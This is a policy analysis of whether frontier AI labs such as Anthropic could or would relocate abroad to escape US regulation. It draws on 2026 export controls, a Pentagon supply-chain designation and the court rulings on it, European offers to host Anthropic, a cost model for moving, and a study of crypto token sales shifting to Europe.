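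Over the following days, a senior administration official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response to the concern (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the problem was minor, and that applying the same standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases. Dozens of security executives signed a letter supporting its view of the risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and its co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Lutnick.

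On 26 June Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners, while Fable 5 stayed offline. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, which quotes Commerce's letter, the permission covered a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Commerce withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after it had imposed them. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic agreed to do in return:

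- look for security risks and deal with them before others find them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick warned that the department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The government thus gained influence over models Anthropic had not yet built, without passing a law or writing a general rule.

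On the day of the partial clearance, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. It did this without waiting for an order. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, describe OpenAI as acting under pressure. Anthropic's experience had shown every lab what might happen if it refused.

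The order's legal basis was uncertain. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick relied on a section of the 2018 Act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. He also invoked rules about military intelligence users, which apply to specific countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Commerce withdrew it before a court could rule on its legal basis.

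Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A few officials could therefore shut down a lab's best product over a weekend.

### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. It had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025 but did not allow the military to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to include the phrase "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept similar wording, and it refused on 26 February.

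On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems created a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to the court's opinion as recounted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The restrictions cover use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work.

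Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026). In August she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

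The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April the court refused to pause the second designation, even though it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The judges disagreed about what a supply-chain risk is. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines it as a danger that someone will sabotage, manipulate or otherwise interfere with a system to disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant spies and saboteurs. The majority held that motive did not matter, so a supplier that openly enforces limits on how the military uses its product can be a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented and would have limited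 the law to deliberate subversion through deception.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the majority's reading lets the government punish ordinary contract terms. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, has an interest in a narrower reading, but the dissent raises the same concern.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the second designation stands for now. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would agree to rehear it, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

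The designation did much less damage than the June order. The whole $200 million contract equals about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the company kept growing quickly without Pentagon work. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth's terms and go to court, whereas it obeyed Lutnick within hours. But a ban on all business between defence contractors and Anthropic would have been much more dangerous than the designation, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell cloud services to the military.

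### Whether the government could stop a lab from leaving

In a February 2026 piece for Redwood Research, written before either dispute peaked, Anders Woodruff argued that the executive branch could easily stop a frontier lab from leaving. The president can tighten export controls and use emergency powers under a 1977 law without asking Congress, and people who violate either can go to prison. Banks, cloud companies and shipping firms would face the same penalties for helping, so the lab would have to move almost everything by itself. It could hardly smuggle its chips out, since smugglers typically move a few thousand at a time and a frontier lab would need to move millions.

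The lab could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad. Woodruff thinks it would then lose its place at the frontier unless it was already far ahead. It would lose its American compute and investors, and almost all major international banks would refuse its business to protect their own access to the United States. US officials could also press foreign chip makers to cut it off. Staff would remember much of what they had learned, but probably not enough to make up for the lost models and code.

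Woodruff expects the political reaction to a lab leaving to be as strong as if the weapons maker Lockheed Martin announced a move to Canada. He also thinks stopping a lab from leaving would be easier than nationalising it, because the president cannot seize private property without Congress. If he is right, labs cannot credibly threaten to leave when they negotiate over regulation.

The June order supports Woodruff's claim about speed. Commerce needed one letter to make Anthropic withdraw its best models, and no other agency had to agree. But Anthropic was not trying to leave the United States, and it had strong reason to settle quickly because it would remain under US jurisdiction. A lab that had already decided to leave might fight harder.

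**Courts.** A court ruled against President Trump's tariffs, which also relied on the 1977 Act. Woodruff argues that the ruling does not extend to a ban on transactions because a ban, unlike a tariff, is not a tax. The TikTok cases of 2020 are a more difficult precedent for his argument. Federal judges blocked orders issued against the app under the same Act, partly because the Act does not let the president restrict "informational materials". A lab could argue that its model weights are informational materials, a question no court has settled.

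Export controls are harder to challenge. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on court review of federal agencies, so a lab would have to show that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The Anthropic cases suggest that the outcome could depend heavily on which court hears the challenge. One judge blocked a designation within about three weeks, while another court left a nearly identical one in place for months and then upheld it.

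If a president froze a lab's accounts or stopped its suppliers from serving it, the lab could run out of compute long before a court ruled, even if it would eventually win. Courts could protect a lab that stays in the US and fights over one contract much better than one that is halfway through moving abroad.

**Leniency on chip exports.** The Trump administration has approved some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, so it seems unlikely to stop an American company from moving to Britain. Woodruff replies that chip sales are different because Nvidia's profits, jobs and taxes stay in the United States. Selling chips also makes other countries dependent on American technology, and the government can stop future sales more easily than it can bring back a lab.

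The first of these points is weaker for a partial move. If a lab went to London but kept buying Nvidia chips and Amazon's cloud services, most of its spending would still go to the United States. Nvidia and Amazon would then have a financial interest in the lab being allowed to leave, and they have far more influence in Washington than a lab alone. But the administration has become stricter about models and remote access since Woodruff wrote. The June order and the November rule both went further than the administration's record on chip sales would have suggested.

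**A gradual move.** A lab might also leave in steps that each look like normal business. It could rent new capacity in Norway, open a larger research office in London, hire mainly abroad and change its headquarters last. Woodruff expects a strong reaction to this too, and cites the Biden-era requirement to keep half of a company's compute in the United States as evidence of political will. But the Trump administration never enforced that requirement and has now repealed it. This suggests the administration minds compute abroad less than he assumes, at least when an American company owns the compute.

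This seems the best objection to Woodruff's argument. Officials would have to decide when ordinary expansion had become an exit, and companies invested in the new sites would lobby them to wait. A listed lab would disclose its major contracts, so the government would see each step but might still not act.

A gradual move would still leave the lab exposed for years, because officials could hold up its replacement chips, as they could Nscale's in Norway. They could also pressure the host country. The November rule lists import restrictions and tighter chip controls among the penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. These threats concern access by China and other embargoed countries, but Woodruff notes that the US government has pressured allies before. It has threatened them to enforce its chip controls, and it has used sanctions to make European companies stop trading with Iran. A lab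 could move much of its operation before anyone objected, but it would remain exposed to US pressure until it had a source of advanced chips that the United States did not control.

### When power without rules makes leaving attractive

The same powers can give a lab a reason to want to leave. In its June statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block dangerous models, provided officials used a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company can plan for a known testing requirement, but not for a letter that arrives on a Friday evening, gives no detailed reasons and takes effect at once.

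The supply-chain ruling adds to this uncertainty. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that American companies now risk punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A foreign supplier could also lose its Pentagon work, but it would have less other US business for an administration to threaten.

Anthropic was preparing its share sale when the June order arrived, and Roytburg described the government's ability to switch off its main product as a problem for the company's pitch to investors. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst she interviewed, expected the two sides to reconcile within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. They did not reconcile that quickly. He also predicted a "chilling effect" on research, because a lab that fears losing billions in revenue may delay its next model. Five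 months later, investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had expected, so they do not seem to have treated the risk as decisive.

Foreign customers may react more strongly than investors, because they lost access over a concern that had nothing to do with them. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch" and renewed their calls for AI that Europe controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe how competitors used the episode in their marketing. The next day, the Chinese lab Z.ai released a model that anyone could download and run on their own machines, and the Japanese lab Sakana advertised its model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to consider downloadable models.

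Z.ai's model appeared a day after the order, so the company must have built it well before then. That makes it hard to believe the model was a response to the order, although Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the new models that way. Z.ai could, however, change its sales pitch overnight, and customers could switch suppliers almost as fast.

Foreign employees also have reason to worry, because the June order barred those at Anthropic from using the models they had helped build, and the company could only negotiate. These researchers can take jobs in London or Paris without an export licence, as long as they take no controlled technology with them. If enough of them left, the government would have kept the lab from moving abroad but weakened it.

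Anthropic's customers and staff can respond to an unpredictable government more easily than the company can. If foreign customers left, Anthropic would be poorer and more dependent on American buyers, including the government. Its long contracts with American suppliers would still bind it, and leaving the United States would be no easier.

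## Whether a lab would leave to escape safety rules

No frontier lab has yet faced a safety rule burdensome enough to make leaving the United States tempting. The closest test came in 2026, when politicians in Germany, Britain and Austria tried to attract Anthropic during its disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department.

### The European offers to Anthropic

In March, Matthias Mieves, the digital policy spokesperson of Germany's Social Democrats, proposed that Europe offer Anthropic a new base in a city such as Berlin, Paris or Munich. European pension funds and other public investors would help pay for it, and governments would promise to work with the company. Mieves told the German broadcaster DW that the plan would probably fail and that he wanted to provoke a debate (*AI: Could Germany adopt Anthropic?*, 2026). Daniel Abbou, who heads a German AI industry association, replied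 that Anthropic depended on Amazon, Google and American capital markets, and that a move might endanger its contracts and funding. He thought a joint research lab in Europe was more realistic.

In April, staff at Britain's science and technology ministry drew up proposals for Anthropic to expand its London office and to have a dual listing of its shares in London and the United States. The prime minister's office supported the work, and officials planned to present the proposals to Dario Amodei when he visited in late May. One person familiar with the proposals called the dual listing "the dream", according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, had separately written to Amodei to invite the company to the city. The reported proposals included no computing capacity.

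After the June export order, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the European Commission that the EU should explore Anthropic's "strategic establishment and participation" in the bloc. He offered legal certainty, market access, capital and compatible values. Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* reported on 28 June that he did not explain how this would work. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) notes that he could have meant a subsidiary, an ownership stake or merely a promise to keep data in Europe. Two days later the Commerce Department withdrew its restrictions, which removed the immediate reason for the letter.

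Anthropic did expand in London. By 16 April, before Amodei's planned visit, it had announced a 158,000-square-foot office with room for about 800 people. At the time it employed just over 200 people in the city, 60 of them AI researchers, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026). Companies usually need months to find and negotiate an office that size, so the British proposals probably did not prompt the decision. In December, before the Pentagon dispute came to a head, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025) reported that both companies were also looking for more space in Dublin.

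*Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion* (Quinn) reports that the company attributed its expansion to Britain's ambitious customers and strong pool of AI researchers. OpenAI, Google and the coding-tool company Cursor were also taking more space in London, according to *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026). These companies had no comparable dispute with Washington, so Anthropic might well have expanded even without its dispute.

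British officials did not get the dual listing they wanted. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November and offered shares to individual investors in the United Kingdom through RetailBook, a British platform, according to Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*. British rules that took effect in January 2026 let a company do this without preparing a separate British prospectus. SpaceX had used the same route in June to sell $364 million of shares, about 0.4 percent of its public sale, according to DoNews's *Anthropic向英国个人投资者配售渠道曝光* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Anthropic Loophole Could Cost UK Secondary Listings* warn that other American-listed companies may now decide against listing in London too.

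Anthropic's choice of Nasdaq is only weak evidence that a lab would stay in the United States under strict safety rules. The company was already talking to Wall Street banks about a listing when Britain drew up its proposals, and DW reports that it had filed its plans days before the June order. A company can also list in New York and operate elsewhere.

None of the offers would have helped Anthropic escape safety rules. CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current US state law, so a move to Vienna or Berlin would have brought more regulation. Mieves and Pröll presented European law as an attraction. The Recursive, a European technology publication, notes that this was a reversal, because critics had long predicted that the EU's AI Act would keep frontier labs away. Anthropic did not leave for countries that offered sympathy and little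 compute, but the episode does not show what a lab would do if American rules threatened its main business and another country had enough chips.

### Leicht's argument about compute and capital

The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in March 2026 that Europe could not poach a frontier lab, however unhappy the lab was with Washington. He thought people hoping to attract Anthropic were treating it as an ordinary software company that would move if its engineers preferred Paris to San Francisco. In his view, a lab's location depends far more on compute and capital markets than on staff preferences.

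Leicht compares the roughly one million Amazon chips that Anthropic was due to use with the EU's public supercomputers, which have about 57,000 AI chips in total. The comparison is rough because the chips differ in power, but all the EU's public machines combined would still fall far short of replacing Amazon's chips. Europe could build more, but a lab would have to keep up with its rivals in the meantime. Leicht adds that Anthropic is especially unwilling to accept a temporary setback because it believes the next few years will be decisive.

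His argument about capital is now weaker for Anthropic, which has the money from its listing and could spend some of it abroad. It currently applies better to OpenAI, which has not yet listed. His argument about compute still applies to both.

Leicht also argues that a foreign offer would not even give a lab leverage in Washington, because the government would have to believe the lab might accept. If officials know that the lab cannot leave, a public invitation makes it look disloyal, and it may have to refuse emphatically to avoid punishment. By this reasoning, Pröll's published letter was more likely to embarrass Anthropic than to help it.

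Leicht would prefer allied democracies to attract a sizeable minority of American labs' compute and business. They could offer long government contracts, faster permits for power plants, lower corporate taxes and copyright rules as permissive as America's. The hosts would gain tax revenue and some assurance that a lab would keep serving them, because they could act against its local data centres if it stopped. He thinks Washington might accept this if the hosts presented it as an investment in American companies.

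The London expansion suggests that he is right about compute but may give too little weight to staff. London's researchers and customers were enough to attract an Anthropic office for 800 people, though the company's main data centres stayed in the United States. His plan also shows how countries could compete for labs on regulation without asking them to move their headquarters, for example by loosening copyright law to win a data centre.

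### When a move would pay

Leicht's argument suggests a simple rule for deciding whether a lab would gain financially from leaving. A move pays only if

*A* > *S* + *D* + *K* + *pL*

where:

- *A* is the regulatory cost that the lab avoids by moving;
- *S* is the value of stranded commitments, meaning payments for American compute that the lab can no longer use or resell;
- *D* is the profit it loses because the move delays its work;
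- *K* is the extra cost of raising money abroad;
- *p* is the chance that the US government blocks the move or cuts the lab off, and *L* is what the lab would lose if that happened.

The table applies the rule to a lab like Anthropic. The percentages are illustrative assumptions, and the amounts they apply to come mostly from Anthropic's filings and share sale.

| Cost of moving | Assumption | Amount |
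| --- | --- | --- |
| Stranded commitments | 10 percent of $475 billion in cloud contracts | $47.5 billion |
| Profit lost to delay | Half of third-quarter revenue after compute costs, for a year | $14.2 billion |
| Dearer capital | $100 billion of new money costs 3 percentage points more for five years | $15.0 billion |
| Expected loss from being blocked | A 10 percent chance of losing the firm's entire $1.5 trillion value | $150.0 billion |
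| Total | | $226.7 billion |

The $475 billion is the lower of Kahn's two counts of Anthropic's commitments. The same 10 percent would be about $28 billion if applied to the minimums in Anthropic's three main cloud contracts, and about $90 billion if applied to all $900.9 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations.

The true percentage would depend on the market for compute. While chips are scarce, Amazon or Google could probably find another customer for capacity that Anthropic abandoned, and might agree to reduce what Anthropic owed. During a glut, they would have good reason to demand full payment. A lab could avoid abandoning capacity by continuing to use its American data centres from abroad, but those data centres would remain under US jurisdiction.

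The estimate for delay is probably too low, because it assumes that Anthropic's revenue would otherwise have stayed at its third-quarter level. The last row may overstate the loss in one respect, since a lab that the government stopped early might carry on in the United States. But a 10 percent chance of being blocked is low if Anders Woodruff is right that officials could easily prevent a departure. Each extra percentage point adds $15 billion to the expected cost, so raising the chance from 10 to 14 percent would add more than all of the lab's stranded contracts.

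Current state laws cost far less than any of these items. New York's RAISE Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. Suppose a lab spent $50 million a year complying with state AI laws and paid ten $1 million fines every year. That would total $600 million over ten years, while moving would cost nearly 400 times as much. The yearly $60 million is about what Anthropic earned in eight hours in the third quarter.

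Even $50 million a year may overstate what the laws add to a lab's costs. CSIS finds that the state bills that became law mostly require what companies already do, such as writing a safety framework and assessing a model's dangerous abilities. Stricter requirements have been harder to pass. New York's legislators removed compulsory outside evaluations from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and California's legislators added a similar requirement to their 2025 law and then removed it, though Illinois has kept one.

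The calculation leaves out some costs of these laws that are hard to estimate. A published safety framework might help a competitor, and an incident report might alarm customers. But if moving costs $227 billion, leaving would make sense only if a rule reduced Anthropic's value by at least about 15 percent and the lab could avoid all of that loss by going abroad. Fines and paperwork on the present scale cost far less than that.

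### A rule that forbids release until a lab shows safety

The result changes if the government forbids a lab to train or release a new model until the lab has shown that the model is safe. A lab might fail to meet this standard for years, because there is no agreed method of proving that a frontier model is safe. It could still sell its existing models, but competitors abroad would overtake them.

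The US has no such rule, though officials have discussed something close to it. In spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of a model that could find software vulnerabilities by itself, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett talked of releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe". According to CSIS, the government then adopted the voluntary scheme in the June executive order. In 2023, OpenAI itself called for governments to license powerful models.

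Leaving could save a lab at most roughly its whole value. Suppose a strict rule would destroy 60 percent of Anthropic's value, or $900 billion, and leaving would avoid the entire loss. The stranded contracts, delay and more expensive capital in the table would cost only $76.7 billion in total. Anthropic would then gain by leaving unless it thought the chance of being blocked was above about 55 percent.

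Doubling all three financial costs would lower that figure only to about 50 percent. If the rule threatened the lab's entire value, the figure would rise to 95 percent, because the lab would have almost nothing to lose by trying.

Some of the financial costs would also no longer be a reason to stay. If a rule forbade Anthropic to train new models, many of the chips it had rented for training would sit idle in the United States, and it would owe Amazon and Google for them whether it stayed or left. Delay would matter less too, since a lab that cannot release its next model at home loses little time by rebuilding abroad. Leicht's argument depends on American rivals pulling ahead while the departed lab waits for data centres. A federal rule that held back every American lab would remove much of that pressure, although Chinese labs could still catch up.

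Legal barriers would therefore have to be the main obstacle to leaving, and a government that imposed such a rule would have strong reasons to use them. If it believed that an untested model could cause a catastrophe, it would be very unlikely to let a lab train the same model in Norway. The June order showed that officials could act against a lab within hours. A stricter rule would probably raise the chance that the government would block a move, so the 10 percent in the table is much too low for this case.

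That depends on the same government wanting both the rule and its enforcement. A later president who disliked the rule might let a lab leave. If California imposed the ban and the federal government opposed it, a lab would not need to go abroad.

### Moves that stop short of leaving

A lab can escape some rules without giving up its American suppliers, investors or headquarters. Most of the costs in the table then shrink or disappear, so much smaller differences between rules could affect its decisions.

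**Moving between states** is the easiest option. A lab that moves its offices from California to Texas keeps its cloud contracts and its stock market listing, and it needs no export licence. How much it escapes a state's rules depends on how the state defines who must comply. Building in Nevada avoids a rule for data centres in California, but not a rule for developers that serve Californians. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers.

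The limited evidence suggests that current laws have not driven Anthropic out of the states that passed them. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The next month, Anthropic was looking for 250,000 to 450,000 square feet of office space in Manhattan, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Seeks New Manhattan Office Space in NYC Expansion* (2026). Even the lower figure is more than one and a half times the size of the new London office. The search suggests that the Act worried Anthropic little, but it is weaker evidence about whether a harsher law would, because the Act might have applied to the company even without a Manhattan office.

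Placing a training run or a release abroad requires more planning. A single training run uses only part of a lab's compute, most of which goes to serving customers and running experiments. If a rule applied to training on American soil, the lab could rent a foreign site for that run and keep everything else at home. It would need to find a site big enough, and officials could still restrict the technology it sent there. If the rule applied only to release in the United States, the lab could sell the new model in Britain and Japan while it waited for American approval.

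A regulator could easily miss this kind of arbitrage, because the lab's address, staff and share listing would stay the same. The arbitrage might also defeat the purpose of the rule, because a model that could help someone build a weapon is no safer if it was trained in Norway, and its misuse abroad could harm people in the United States.

**Shifting new investment** is easier still. A lab that has not yet signed a contract abandons no existing investment by choosing another country, and the US government is less likely to object to a new site abroad than to a departure. Strict rules could therefore slow a lab's growth in the United States without making it leave. Officials would find this slowdown hard to measure because they would have to estimate how much the lab would have built without the rules. The offices in London and Dublin are not clear examples, because the companies had ordinary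 commercial reasons to open them.

A lab that moved to Europe would not have to abandon the contracts it had signed there. As its older American commitments expired, *S* would fall. A lab that had no intention of leaving in 2026 might find the choice between staying and leaving much more evenly balanced in 2033, when the first of Anthropic's three main cloud contracts ends.

**Lobbying** lets a lab try to change the rule instead of escaping it. According to Abiri, in their 2025 submissions to the White House, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, and Google asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic told officials that authoritarian governments were already courting American AI companies, though its complaint was about energy. A $100 million lobbying campaign would be expensive by political standards, but it would be less than 0.05%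 of the cost of the move in the table.

Warnings about relocation are part of this lobbying. A lab can benefit from threatening to leave even if it never would, as long as legislators cannot tell. Outsiders do not know what a lab expects a move to cost, so they have reason to compare its warnings with its contracts. If a company has just signed a 20-year electricity contract in Kentucky, that suggests it does not expect to leave.

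### Rules that apply to anyone who sells in a market

Legislators can reduce the gain from moving by regulating models sold in their market, wherever the seller is based, as the EU's AI Act does. OpenAI would face the same European duties if it moved to Singapore.

In the decision rule, this lowers *A*. Suppose half of the $900 billion loss from the strict rule came from its limits on selling to Americans. Those limits would still apply after a move, so the lab would avoid only $450 billion by leaving. A roughly 25 percent chance of being blocked would then be enough to make the move unprofitable, compared with 55 percent before. If other large markets adopted similar rules, the lab would avoid even less.

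CSIS compared nine American, European and voluntary schemes and found the same four duties for developers in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing at least part of it, assessing risks and reducing them. The schemes differ in which companies and dangers they cover. A lab that left the United States to avoid these duties would still face them in Europe, and probably in its contracts with large customers too.

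This approach is weaker against dangers that arise before a sale. A lab could train a powerful model abroad and use it only for its own research, but thieves could still steal the model, or it could cause harm inside the company. A government could address this by making access to its market depend on how a company trained and protected all of its models, including those it kept to itself. It would then need inspectors in another country or reliable records from there, which are harder to get than a test of the finished product.

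The government also needs a market that the lab would not want to lose, and the United States has more such customers than most countries. The EU can shape companies' behaviour worldwide because they want European customers, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". The Recursive argues that this influence cannot supply Europe with chips or electricity. That is true, but a government does not need to host a lab's data centres to get the lab to test its models.

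### What happened to crypto token sales

Some businesses would give up much less than a frontier lab by leaving the United States. In the late 2010s, many start-ups raised money through *initial coin offerings* (ICOs), selling digital tokens over the internet to buyers around the world. In July 2017 an SEC report concluded that the tokens of the DAO, an investment scheme run largely by software, were securities. This meant that many other token sales might also have to follow US securities law.

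Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, examined whether token sales shifted to Europe after the SEC's report. They counted monthly launches in eight world regions from January 2014 to December 2021. Their main calculation measures how much more Europe's count rose after the report than the other regions' counts did, adjusting for the usual differences between regions and for worldwide booms and slumps.

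They found that Europe gained about 14 more launches a month than other regions did. Europe's average rose by 16.1, from 2.6 launches a month to 18.7, while the average for each of the other seven regions rose by 2.2, from 0.5 to 2.7.

Several checks support the result. The gap between Europe and the other regions had not been widening before July 2017, but it began to widen soon afterwards. Repeating the calculation with each other region as the destination gave figures well below Europe's, the highest being about 4.4 for Asia. Leaving out the European countries best known for crypto, including Switzerland, Malta and Estonia, reduced the estimate to 5.7 launches a month.

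However, the headline figure overstates the shift. Europe was already the biggest region for token sales, so a worldwide boom would have added more launches there than elsewhere even if nobody had moved. Launches outside Europe grew about 5.4-fold. At that rate, Europe would have had about 14.1 launches a month, and its actual 18.7 was roughly a third higher. On that measure, only about 4.6 of the 14 extra launches a month reflect faster growth in Europe. Its share of all launches rose from 43 percent to 50 percent.

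The study also gives little direct evidence that businesses left the United States. If many had left, launches in North America should have fallen behind those in other regions, but the same calculation gives North America a small positive figure of about 1.3. New companies may have started in Europe instead of America, or Europe may have grown for unrelated reasons. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the SEC's report caused the shift. They compared only eight regions, and crypto markets were changing in other ways at around the same time. They also classified many sellers by where their company was registered, which might not be where anyone worked.

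If the SEC's report did cause some of the shift, the decision rule explains why. The drawbacks of moving were so small for a token seller that even a modest increase in legal risk could outweigh them. A seller needed a legal entity, some software and a website, and could move in weeks. It had no billion-dollar compute contracts to abandon and no data centre for US officials to seize. Its buyers were already spread around the world, so moving did not necessarily make raising money more expensive.

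Token sellers that moved could still fall under US securities law if they sold to Americans, so some excluded American buyers. They could do this because they needed to raise money only once and could find enough of it elsewhere. A frontier lab needs customers every month to pay for its chips. It could imitate the token sellers only in the parts of its business that are as easy to move, such as its place of incorporation or the subsidiary that formally releases a model.
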